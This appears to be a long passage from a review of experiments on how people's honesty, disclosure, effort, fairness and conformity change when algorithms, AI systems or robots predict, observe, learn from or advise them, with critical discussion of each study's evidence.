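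The other proposed cause is moral wiggle room, meaning an ambiguity that lets people act selfishly without feeling guilty. An investor who sees a low prediction and invests anyway may be showing trust, or may not care much about being repaid. A borrower who assumes the second has an excuse to keep more. When borrowers knew the investor had seen the algorithm's low prediction, they thought the investor expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 9.14 when the investor had not seen it. They also returned less.

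Borrowers did not use this excuse when the low prediction came from human experts. They still thought the investor expected little (6.37 units), but they returned almost as much as borrowers without a prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw it as kinder for an investor to ignore an expert's warning, because they believed investors trusted experts more than algorithms. Investors actually expected experts and algorithms to be about equally accurate.

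Participants decided how much to return before they stated what they thought the investor expected. They may have adjusted the stated belief to justify their decision, although they could earn a little money by guessing correctly. Asking the same person what they would do after a high prediction and after a low one may also have hinted that the two answers should differ. That hint can't explain why algorithms and experts had different effects, because everyone who received a prediction answered both questions.

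The stakes were low and the game lasted one round. Bauer and Gill expect weaker effects where contracts, laws or reputations limit what people can do. An employee who learns that software predicted poor performance can't simply stop working, but might put in less effort.

Employers and lenders could easily miss this effect because it makes a scoring system look better than it is. Bauer and Gill told some people the algorithm's predictions and that the investor knew them too. The predictions were 19.4% more accurate for this group than for people who received no predictions.

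### Choices that an AI has already predicted

People may change their behaviour because an AI has made a prediction about them, even if they don't know what the prediction is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a choice between two boxes.

Participants can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. They learn that an AI has already predicted their choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. They don't know the prediction, and nothing they do can change what is in Box B.

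| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever the AI predicted. But if the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both will usually find it empty. This is Newcomb's paradox, and philosophers have long disagreed about which choice is rational.

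The argument for taking only Box B treats a person's choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If *p* is the probability that the prediction is correct, the expected payments are:

only Box B: 3*p*

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*)

Taking Box B alone has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above two thirds. On this reasoning, someone who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time expects $2.70 from taking Box B alone and $1.30 from taking both boxes.

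In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what was in the box. In the second experiment, with 601 people, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. Some participants in the second experiment first talked to a chatbot, which asked about their attitudes to risk and ended by telling them that it knew what they would do next. Of these, 42.0% took only Box B, so the conversation made no detectable difference.

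No AI predicted anything, so the results show only how people respond when they believe one is predicting their choices. Everyone who took only Box B gave up a dollar they could have had.

Naito and Shirado conclude that many people accepted the AI as an authority on their own behaviour, but their data leave room for doubt. On average, participants in the second experiment thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which is below the two thirds needed to justify taking only Box B. Those who took only Box B weren't clearly more confident in the AI than those who took both boxes. Naito and Shirado respond that people must also see their final choice as tied to the one they had expected to make, but they didn't measure this directly for each participant.

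Some participants seem to have misunderstood the task, although everyone had passed a comprehension test. One expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and therefore "did the opposite" by taking only Box B. But if the AI had predicted that this person would take both boxes, Box B would have been empty. People may be tempted to outwit an opponent that predicts their choices in a way that they aren't with a random wheel.

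People also respond this way when a human makes the prediction. In another experiment, 303 people read about similar choices in daily life. In one story, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they will accept interviews elsewhere. Across the stories, people gave up the extra benefit in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

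In the last experiment, 201 people made the box choice five times and saw after each round whether the AI had been right. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Over the rounds, fewer of this group took only Box B, but 30.6% still did so in the final round. That is twice the 15.3% found with the random generator, and Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI still influences people after its predictions have repeatedly been wrong.

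This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The AI's prediction was wrong only when a person took Box B alone, so people who took both boxes saw a correct prediction. The 15.3% also comes from a different experiment, in which people chose only once. People who play several rounds may take Box B alone to see what happens, and a group that played five rounds with a random generator could have shown how common this is. Naito and Shirado left out such a group because random predictions don't reflect a consistent expectation about anyone.

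### Teaching an AI by example

People may also behave differently because an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

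In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. About half of the participants learned that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the $1 to $3 offers than the control group did.

They might have done this to get better offers later, so the second experiment added a group that trained an AI that only other people would encounter. This group rejected low offers about as often as those training an AI they would encounter themselves, and more often than the control group. A rough conversion of the published statistics gives effect sizes (d) of about 0.4 in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

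Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. Unlike the control group, those who were training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder that it was learning from them, so they may have acted partly because they felt watched.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments with the same main result. They also invited participants to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before still behaved differently. The team interprets this as a habit, although the first session may also have led people to think about what they consider fair and stick to it.

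The participants' motives are uncertain. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the team had not asked people why they acted as they did. It quotes Kool as saying that participants "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their natural dislike of unfair offers.

The team's next experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), set fairness against profit. Participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals made by them or by others. Accepting low offers would have earned participants the most, because it paid immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers instead, which Treiman and colleagues see as a sign of intuition rather than calculation. The rejections are good evidence against a purely selfish motive,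 but someone who had thought carefully and decided that the AI should insist on fairness would also have rejected unfair offers.

### Shaping one's own recommendations

Users of music and video services train algorithms every day, usually for their own benefit. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish naive users, who respond to each item as they feel at the time, from strategic users, who also consider what the algorithm will show them next. A strategic user chooses the response that gives the highest total of:

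enjoyment now + expected enjoyment of later recommendations

Someone who enjoys a cat video may skip it so that the recommendation algorithm doesn't show them only cat videos. This choice depends on what they believe about the algorithm, so they may make it even if the algorithm works differently.

Cen and colleagues built a music player and tested it with 750 people. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. The other half did not expect recommendations and were told that the researchers would use their behaviour to study musical preferences. After a warm-up session, participants read one of three randomly chosen descriptions of how the algorithm learns. Those who read that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The descriptions did not affect which songs the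 player offered, so differences in the songs can't explain this result.

A description that mentions the buttons might lead people to press them because they think the researchers want them to. Cen and colleagues reply that, on almost every measure, people who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not. This shows that personal benefit affects behaviour, although the wording of the description may still explain part of the 1.9-fold difference.

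Nearly half of the participants said they act strategically on the services they normally use. Some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones. Others browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

Some people do this to benefit others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users of streaming, music and social media services, and 32 of them had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people see. One user wanted to help creators grow. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who changed what they followed and shared to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. They relied on "folk theories" of how the algorithm works, much as job applicants rely on lay beliefs about what an AI recruiter selects for.

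### Why the reason for the change matters

People who are being graded gain from a high score, so changing the bonus or the grading criteria should change how they work, although the caption writers may also have wanted a human's approval. The borrowers in Bauer and Gill's game gained nothing by matching their score. If the score changed their idea of what others expected, correcting that idea would make more sense than changing the payments.

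The benefits of teaching an AI come later or go only to other people. In Cen and colleagues' model, strategic users should go back to doing what they enjoy once there are no more recommendations to influence. But Treiman and colleagues found that people continued to act differently after the training had ended, which expected future benefits can't explain.

The reason people change their behaviour also affects what an organisation can learn from the data. High grades may show that workers have learned what the grader rewards, and predictions may be accurate partly because people heard them. When people know that an AI is learning from them, their choices may show how they want it to behave rather than how they would normally behave. An AI trained on the bargaining games would overestimate how often people reject low offers when no AI is learning from them.

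## Experiments on honesty and disclosure in front of a machine

Researchers studying whether job applicants embellish more for an AI mostly had to ask them afterwards. Economists have a method that doesn't rely on people admitting they lied. Participants toss a coin or roll a die in private, report the result, and earn more for some results than for others. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with the results expected by chance if everyone were honest.

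### How to measure lies that nobody sees

Suppose 100 people toss a coin ten times each and earn money for every win they report. About 500 of their 1,000 tosses will really be wins. If they report 620 wins, and nobody has reported a win as a loss, they must have turned about 120 of their 500 losses into wins. That is a cheating rate of 24%. For any share of reported wins p, the cheating rate m is

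m = 2p − 1

This rate is the share of losses that people misreported, not the share of people who lied. A rate of 24% could mean that about a quarter of the group lied about every loss, or that everyone lied about roughly one loss. The pattern of reports helps distinguish the two. An honest person has about one chance in a thousand of winning all ten tosses, so several perfect scores in a small group suggest that some people lied about every loss.

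Luck limits what the method can detect. If 85 honest people toss ten coins each, their share of wins will usually fall between about 47% and 53%. The formula doubles any error in p, so an honest group could easily appear to have a cheating rate of 6%. Studies of this size can reveal widespread cheating but will miss a few small lies.

### Reporting to a person or to a machine

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) reports two experiments that used the coin task with 848 people from two universities in Zurich. In the first, 468 people tossed coins at home and could earn up to 20 Swiss francs (about $20). Some reported their results to an experimenter, either in a Skype call without video or in a text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

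People misreported 7.6% of their losses when they called a person and 23.4% when they used the form. The rate was 11.8% in the text chat, not clearly different from the call, and 20.2% on the automated line, close to the form. Hearing a human voice therefore made little difference unless a person was on the line.

The experimenters knew everyone's name, would see all the results however people reported them, and had promised not to ask questions. Using a machine therefore only spared people from lying in front of another person.

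People were more likely to tell large lies to a machine than to a person. An honest person has a 5.5% chance of winning eight or more tosses, but 8.4% of those who reported to a person and 20.9% of those who reported to a machine claimed such a score. More believable scores of six or seven were about equally common in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues conclude from this pattern that people care less about their image when they report to a machine. Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, because reporting to a person did not affect cautious people more than others.

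The recorded voice was a very limited test of whether human-like features make people more honest, because it could not respond to what people said. A chatbot can respond, but *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) says that Biener and Waeber (2024) also found that people reported more honestly to a human than to a chatbot. However, Maréchal and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which people were about as honest on the telephone as on a computer.

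In the second experiment, 380 people first reported the results of ten coin tosses on an online form. They then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report the results by form or in a call to the experimenter. About half chose the form. People were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round. Someone who had claimed nine wins was therefore about 15 points more likely to choose it than someone who had claimed five.

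This suggests that dishonest people prefer to report to a machine. The preference may be stronger than these figures show, because some people with high scores were just lucky. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could offer customers both channels and look more closely at those who avoid talking to a person. But half of all participants chose the form, so a company would mostly be checking people who simply like forms.

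### When the machine can catch a lie

Participants in the Zurich experiments risked no penalty for lying. Tax offices and online labour platforms increasingly use software to look for false reports, and people might lie less to a machine they expect to spot lies better than a human would.

Protte and Mir Djawadi ran a laboratory experiment in which participants privately saw a random number and reported it, and higher numbers paid more. Either a human or a machine then verified the reports, and participants whose reports were found to be false could face a substantial fine. Some participants knew exactly how the verification worked, while others knew much less.

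People lied about equally to the human and the machine when the rules were clear, but told bigger lies to the machine when the rules were vague. In that case, fewer people exaggerated a little, and more were either completely honest or claimed the highest number. One possible reason is that a small lie seems safer than a big one when a human is checking, because it is more believable. People who don't know how a machine checks reports may see no advantage in a small lie, so they may either claim the maximum or tell the truth.

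Clear rules made people more honest here, just as explaining the AI to job applicants made them embellish less. But neither made people more honest with the machine than with the human.

Delegation is a different situation because the machine makes the false report instead of receiving it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found that people cheated more in a die-roll task when an AI reported for them, especially if they could give it a general goal without explicitly telling it to lie.

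### Pictures of eyes

A machine might make people more honest just by appearing to watch them. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment without a machine, in which Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) put a picture of eyes above the honesty box in a shared coffee room and people paid more for their drinks.

Later attempts to repeat such results have often failed. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) pooled experiments on giving and found no overall effect. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) pooled studies of behaviour such as littering and theft, and found that pictures of eyes reduced it by about a third. Eyes may discourage bad behaviour without encouraging generosity, or studies with positive results may have been easier to publish. Either way, a robot that merely looks at people can't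 be expected to have a large and reliable effect.

### Robots in the room

In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015) built a robotic head with two animated eyes and had it glance around a room like an exam supervisor. Sixty people worked alone, with the robot, or with a human who glanced around in the same way. Neither the robot nor the human could see the participant's screen.

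Participants saw two groups of dots for 1.25 seconds and said which side had more. In two of the three main blocks, one side paid ten cents and the other paid one cent, whichever answer was correct, but the instructions still asked people to be accurate. Hoffman and colleagues subtracted the errors that lost people money from those that earned them money, so that honest mistakes would roughly cancel out. In every 100 rounds, people who were alone made about 29 more profitable errors than costly ones, compared with about 20 for people who were with either the robot or the human.

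The evidence that the robot worked as well as a human is weak. Hoffman and colleagues found a difference from being alone only by combining the robot and human groups, and even then the result was borderline (p = 0.05, in a test that counted only differences in the expected direction). A separate analysis of accuracy found no sign that it mattered who was in the room. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a substantial difference between the robot's effect and the human's.

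At the end, participants also rated their guilt on a 7-point scale. The average was 2.42 for people who had been with the human, 2.20 for those who had been alone and 1.50 for those who had been with the robot. If the difference is real, people may behave better near a robot but feel little guilt when they don't.

Some of the same researchers then tested a robot outside the laboratory. For *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016) put a plate of sweet snacks marked "Reserved" on a table in a university common area. They left the plate unattended in three sessions, had a person sit beside it in three, and placed a robot beside it in three.

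| Beside the food | People who passed within two metres | People who looked | People who took food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 308 | 106 | 9 |
| A human | 210 | 95 | 2 |
| A robot | 303 | 219 | 15 |

The robot attracted far more attention than the human did, but about 7% of those who looked took food, close to the 8% who did when nobody was there. Passers-by talked about the robot and tested it. One student told a friend, "It's not listening. It's a robot, we could take a cookie."

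But 13 of the 15 people who took food in front of the robot did so in a single session. Of the 117 people who looked in the other two robot sessions, 2 took food, about the same rate as with the human. People also tended to help themselves after seeing somebody else do it, so one bold student may have influenced several others. The results show that a robot doesn't always deter people from taking food, but they can't show how often it does.

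### Robots that react to cheating

In a series of experiments, Sofia Petisca and colleagues varied what the robot did. Participants silently guessed whether the top or the bottom of a virtual die would show the higher number, threw the die, and then reported their guess. An honest person would be right about half the time.

In *Cheating with robots* (Petisca, Esteves and Paiva, 2019), 72 people played a game alone, with a robot that watched silently, or with a robot that watched and gave instructions. Those playing alone reported being right 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the silent robot and 58% with the talking one. Only the silent-robot result was compatible with honesty, and the team concluded that this robot prevented cheating and the talking one did not. But the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.36), so chance could easily explain the pattern.

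*Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot* (Petisca, Leite and colleagues, 2022) tested a robot that responded to suspicious scores. The 123 participants each threw a die 48 times and earned the number of points on the side they said they had guessed. An honest player would score about 168 on average, and 210 points earned a second cinema ticket. After each of the first three rounds of twelve throws, the robot made a remark such as "Do not be a cheater" if the player had scored at least 52 in that round, which about 5% of honest players would do. Otherwise, it commented on the player's progress. A second group played with a robot that made neutral remarks whatever the score, and a third group played alone.

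By the last round, players who were alone reported being right 76% of the time, compared with 72% for those with the neutral robot and 60% for those with the reacting robot. By the coin-toss formula, the three groups misreported about 52%, 44% and 20% of their wrong guesses, respectively.

People clearly cheated less with the reacting robot than when they were alone. The evidence that it reduced cheating more than the neutral robot is weaker, because the published comparison fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). In her doctoral thesis, *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours* (2020), Petisca compared only the two robots in the last round and found a significant difference (p = 0.018). Because this result depends on the choice of test, the experiment needs repeating with more people.

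It's also unclear why the reacting robot worked. When the robot says "Do not be a cheater", players learn that it can detect cheating, are reminded that cheating is wrong, and may wonder whether it will tell the researchers. Petisca and colleagues favour the moral reminder as the explanation, partly because people did not clearly feel more watched by the reacting robot than by the neutral one.

Merely showing a robot on a screen seems to have little effect on cheating. According to Petisca's thesis, people playing at home in front of a video of a watching robot cheated as much as people playing alone. *Cheating in the Presence of a Robot*, a conference abstract by Esteves, Petisca and Paiva (2018), describes an online dice game with 160 people. A personality test for honesty and humility predicted cheating only among those who played in front of a moving picture of a robot. The test did not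 predict cheating in the experiment with the reacting robot.

Even a robot on a screen can influence people if it seems to respond to what they do. Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska (2021), in *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, had people tell an on-screen robot called iCub whether it had remembered a sequence of colours correctly. A truthful answer earned 5 cents. A lie earned 15 cents two thirds of the time and lost 15 cents otherwise, so lying and telling the truth paid the same on average. After each answer, the robot either looked up at the person or looked away.

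The 30 people in the analysis were more likely to tell the truth in the next round if the robot had looked at them after a lie. A look after a truthful answer made no detectable difference. The look did not show whether they had been caught, but most participants thought it expressed doubt or suspicion. They had some reason to, because the researchers had programmed the robot to look up twice as often after a false answer as after a true one. The evidence only just meets the standard the researchers set, and barely half of the original participants believed the robot was on a live video link.

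*"No Chit Chat!" A Warning From a Physical Versus Virtual Robot Invigilator* (Ahmad and Refik, 2022) describes an experiment with a small robot programmed to warn people who talked or kept turning their heads towards a neighbour. Twenty-six people took programming quizzes in pairs, once with the physical robot and once with a version on a screen. Each person had the other's answers on the back of their own paper and could earn up to £5 for correct answers.

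People talked roughly twice as often in front of the virtual robot as in front of the physical one, but attempts to cheat were rare and did not differ clearly (12% with the physical robot and 19% with the virtual one). The experiment had no quiz without a robot, so it can't show whether either version prevented cheating. Ahmad and Refik also found that people who received more warnings from the virtual robot talked more. Talking triggered the warnings, so this doesn't mean that they backfired.

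Some people found ways around the system. One looked at a neighbour's paper without moving their head, and slid the answers towards the neighbour. If a machine can detect only certain signs of cheating, people may learn to avoid those signs.

### Why some machines make people more honest

The studies seem to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Maréchal and colleagues compared dealing with a machine to dealing with a person, while most of the robot experiments compared being with a robot to being alone. People can be less honest with a machine than with a person but still more honest than they would be alone.

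| Machine | Could it detect lying? | What could follow? | Effect on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online form or recorded voice | No | Experimenters saw the report later | Less honest than with a person |
| Robot glancing around | No | Nothing | Perhaps more honest than alone |
| Robot beside food | Apparently not | Nothing, as far as people knew | No reliable difference from no observer |
| Robot reacting to high scores | It seemed to | A remark | More honest than alone |
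| iCub on a screen | It seemed to | A look, and random penalties for lying | More honest after a look that followed a lie |
| Machine auditor | Yes | A fine | As honest as with a human if the rules were clear |

The most consistent pattern is that people respond to a machine that seems to notice what they are doing. A recorded voice and a robot making neutral remarks both talk, but neither gives any sign of noticing a lie. In an experiment by Mol and colleagues (2020), cited by Protte and Mir Djawadi, people cheated less in front of a digital character that seemed aware of the situation, even though it couldn't intervene.

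A machine doesn't always need the power to punish to make people more honest, since the reacting robot could only talk. A machine with that power may still fail to prevent large lies, because people lied more to the machine auditor when they didn't know how it worked.

It is less clear how much people's honesty depends on whether a human will find out about the lie. In Zurich, the experimenters saw every report, and people still cheated more through a machine. But a high score was only suspicious and didn't prove that someone had lied. None of these experiments compared a machine that flags possible lies without telling anyone with one that reports them to a teacher or an employer, as real monitoring software often does.

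### Telling a machine embarrassing truths

If people care less about how a machine evaluates them than how a person does, they should find it easier to tell a machine about their drinking, debts or depression. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) tested this in *It's Only a Computer*. Participants had a health interview with a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. Some believed a computer controlled it, and others believed a person did.

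Participants who believed a computer was controlling the virtual human said they were less afraid of disclosing personal information and less concerned with making a good impression than those who believed a person was controlling it. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. All participants spoke to a virtual human, so its appearance can't explain the difference. However, the observers rated only openness, and no one could check whether the answers were true.

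In *Self disclosure on computer forms* (1996), Weisband and Kiesler pooled 39 studies and found that people disclosed more on computer questionnaires, especially when the alternative was a face-to-face interview and the questions were sensitive. Richman, Kiesler and colleagues (1999) found that, overall, people distorted their answers to look good about as much on computer questionnaires as on paper ones. People therefore seem to open up because no interviewer is present, so a paper questionnaire can have much the same effect.

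People might confess more because they are exaggerating their problems, so Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) compared university graduates' survey answers with the university's records. Graduates reported sensitive facts, such as poor grades, more often and more accurately on a website than to a human telephone interviewer. Results for an automated telephone line fell in between.

Unlike these forms, an AI interviewer can ask about what a person has just said. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may give a human interviewer answers that make them look good. There is still little direct evidence on this.

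*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes two rounds of AI telephone interviews that included questions about personal finances, crime and violence. In follow-up surveys, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI as with a human. Much of this majority felt no difference. Nobody in the first round preferred the AI, and six people did in the second. These comfort ratings also don't show whether respondents answered truthfully.

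Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained human, and the students knew which they had. Each student described a time they had received help with their studies and a time they had needed help but not asked for it, which some may have found mildly embarrassing.

Students gave the AI about 65% more text in a similar amount of time. This doesn't show that they were more open with it, because the AI also asked more than twice as many questions, and individual answers tended to be shorter. Answers were about equally specific in both groups, but the study was too small to rule out a fairly large difference.

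Students skipped 22 of the AI's questions and none of the human's. The AI asked more questions, but at the same rate students would have skipped about ten of the human's, so the number of questions probably doesn't fully explain the difference, although a few students may have done most of the skipping. If people feel less need to please a machine, they may also find it easier to refuse to answer. The AI was a small model run on the researchers' own computers, and a more capable interviewer might have given students less reason to skip.

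People can still feel uncomfortable with an AI interviewer. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) analyses the AI-led interviews that participants rated as least comfortable. People who disclosed little were especially uncomfortable when the AI asked for details about sensitive subjects such as discrimination. Because the researchers chose these interviews for their low ratings, they can't tell how common this discomfort is or whether a human interviewer would have done better.

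### Whether less fear of judgement explains both

It may seem odd that a machine could make people both less honest about coin tosses and more honest about their health. A simplified version of the models that economists use shows how one cause could do both. Suppose people choose the report with the highest total of:

money gained + w × how good the report makes them look − discomfort at lying

Falsely claiming nine wins in ten coin tosses earns money but looks suspicious, so people are more likely to do it when they care less about the listener's opinion. Denying a drinking problem earns nothing but looks good, so they are less likely to do it in that case. If people care less about how they look to a machine, they will lie to it more for money and less to protect their image.

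The evidence fits this. The extra lies people told machines in Zurich were the ones likely to arouse suspicion, and the people who spoke more openly to a virtual human were less worried about making a good impression.

Another possible explanation is that people feel less guilty about lying to a machine. In Petisca's thesis, people said it was wrong to be dishonest with a robot but expected to feel little guilt about it. Less guilt would explain why people cheat more, but it can't explain why they are more open, because it would also make it easier to deny a drinking problem. Guilt towards a victim is also unlikely to explain the Zurich results, because the money came from the same researchers whether people reported to a person or a machine.

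People do not always fear judgement less from a machine. The job applicants who were more stressed by an unexplained AI also lied more to get a good score from it. In the formula, looking good was a way for them to gain money, so a lower w would not make them more honest. Some users of a mental health chatbot also found it more judgmental than a human professional, and might tell it less as a result.

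The explanation would be more convincing if a study had tested both halves of it together, but none of these studies asked the same people to report coin tosses for money and to answer embarrassing questions. A study could have people do both tasks with a human and with an AI, and measure how judged they felt each time. This would show whether people admit more about themselves in the same situations in which they lie more for money.

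## Experiments on conformity to robots and AI agents

If people care less about a machine's opinion than a person's, they should also find it easier to disagree with a machine. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested how people respond when a human group disagrees with them. He showed people a line and asked which of three others matched its length. People who worked alone were right 99% of the time. Asch then seated each participant with a group of actors who answered aloud first and all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Participants agreed with the actors in about a third of those rounds, although about a quarter never did.

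Later researchers replaced the actors with robots or on-screen software agents. *Trust Me on This One* extends the method to voice assistants, which have no body.

### Agreeing in public and in private

People may conform because they think the group is probably right (informational conformity) or because they fear its disapproval (normative conformity). Only normative conformity is a response to being judged. Someone who copies three robots because the robots seem to have better eyesight is using them as a source of information.

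Researchers can separate the two by letting some participants answer where the group can't see or hear them. These participants have the same information as those who answer in public, but the group can't disapprove of an answer it doesn't know about. This gives:

informational part = errors in private − errors alone

normative part = errors in public − errors in private

Suppose people choose the wrong line 1% of the time when alone, 10% when they hear the group's answers but write their own in secret, and 35% when they answer aloud. Informational conformity would then account for 9 percentage points of the increase and normative conformity for 25. In Asch's experiments, people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group, as Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) note in *Children conform, adults resist*.

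Many experiments skip the private group and ask an easy question instead. If the answer is obvious, the group's view adds little information, so any conformity is probably normative. This shortcut is less reliable with machines, because people may believe that a machine measures lines better than they do.

### Robots that give wrong answers

In *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues, 2014), people conformed to human actors but not to four small humanoid Nao robots, each with its own outfit and a recorded human voice. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) describes this set-up more fully, with 78 students in New Zealand. Besides judging lines, the students said the past tense of English verbs. The robots or actors always answered first and used the regular "-ed" ending, even where this produced words like "runned".

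| Share of answers ending in "-ed" | Alone | With robots | With humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs with only an irregular form, such as "run" | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Verbs with two accepted forms, such as "dive" | 39% | 43% | 59% |

Students clearly conformed less to robots than to humans. Whether they conformed to robots at all is less certain, because only 19 students sat with them. Based on the published model, robots multiplied the odds of conforming on the clear-cut questions by an estimated factor of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.35 to 9).

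The comparison for the difficult lines was also biased against finding an effect. The team chose the lines on which people working alone had made the most errors, and used those same errors as the baseline. Some of the errors were probably due to chance and would not have recurred in a new group, so the baseline was too high.

Vollmer and colleagues used Asch's original line lengths with 60 adults, who answered alone, with three human actors or with three Nao robots. When the human actors were wrong, participants' odds of answering correctly were about a fifth of those of participants who answered alone. The robots caused no detectable drop, and the margin of error rules out a drop nearly as large as the one the human actors caused. Neither kind of conformity appeared with the robots, though both were possible because participants answered aloud in front of them.

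The team then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. The children made more mistakes with the robots than alone, but only when the robots were wrong, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would match about half the time, because each question had two wrong answers. The analysis appears to treat each child's twelve answers as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

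Vollmer and colleagues interpret the children's behaviour as normative conformity because the lines were easy to judge. But no child answered in private, and the children may have thought that robots see better than they do. An adult had also introduced the robots as fellow participants in an "eye test", and the team accepts that the children may have responded to the authority this gave the robots. If so, they may have feared the adult's disapproval rather than the robots'. A comparison group with human peers would have shown whether robots influence children less than other children do, but children who can act convincingly are hard to find.

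Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) reply in *Adults still can't resist* that people are more likely to meet a robot in a group made up mostly of humans, and conclude that a robot can induce normative conformity in adults. In such a group, however, people may also care what the other humans think.

### A game without an obvious answer

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) suspected that robots had failed to sway adults in earlier line-judging experiments because the correct answer was too obvious. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, 30 people played a card game with three small, snowman-shaped robots. In each round, players chose which of six whimsical pictures best fitted a word such as "irony", and could then change their choice. Half the participants saw how many players had chosen each card, but not who had chosen it, before deciding whether to change. In six of the 20 rounds, all three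 robots chose a plausible card that differed from the participant's.

Participants who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' card in 29% of these rounds, compared with 6% for participants who did not see them.

This game can't cleanly separate the two kinds of conformity. The first choices were anonymous, but a participant whose card had one mark while another had three knew that nobody else had chosen theirs. The final choices appeared on a shared screen with everyone's names, so participants may have switched to avoid standing out.

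Salomons and colleagues think most of the conformity was informational. In one of the six rounds, all the participants initially chose the same card for the word "control", and none switched. When the team asked people why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and nobody mentioned pressure.

Participants who followed the robots and turned out to be right followed them again in 55% of the next such rounds, compared with 29% after turning out to be wrong. A mistake makes the robots a less useful source of information, but gives no obvious reason to fear their disapproval less. However, these percentages come from only about 26 switches.

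Participants who saw the robots' choices reported more pressure on a rating scale than the others did, and those who felt more pressure switched more often (r = 0.63). Salomons, Sebo and colleagues (2021) later concluded in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* that robots cause both kinds of conformity.

### Whether the number of AI agents matters

Language models can give reasons for disagreeing, which the robots did not do. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), a study of 200 people, found that talking to one language model changed people's opinions about as much as talking to a human. Several models that agree with one another might have more influence, either because they seem more likely to be right or because being outnumbered is uncomfortable.

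For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran an online experiment in which 260 people got advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a simple prediction model that was right 70% of the time, and a language model put its reasons into words. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, read the advice and answered again. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the answer given by the AI, or by most of the AIs, switched to it.

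| Prediction | One AI | Three AIs | Five AIs | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 64% | 60% | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 40% | 40% | 56% | 28% |
| Second date | 43% | 45% | 40% | 63% | 35% |

The number of AIs made no clear difference, although with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a ten-point difference. Whether the AIs agreed with one another had a much larger effect.

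A person who cared only about being right would also respond to agreement. If each AI is right with probability *p*, both answers are equally likely beforehand and the AIs make their mistakes independently, then:

odds that the majority is right = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(majority − minority)

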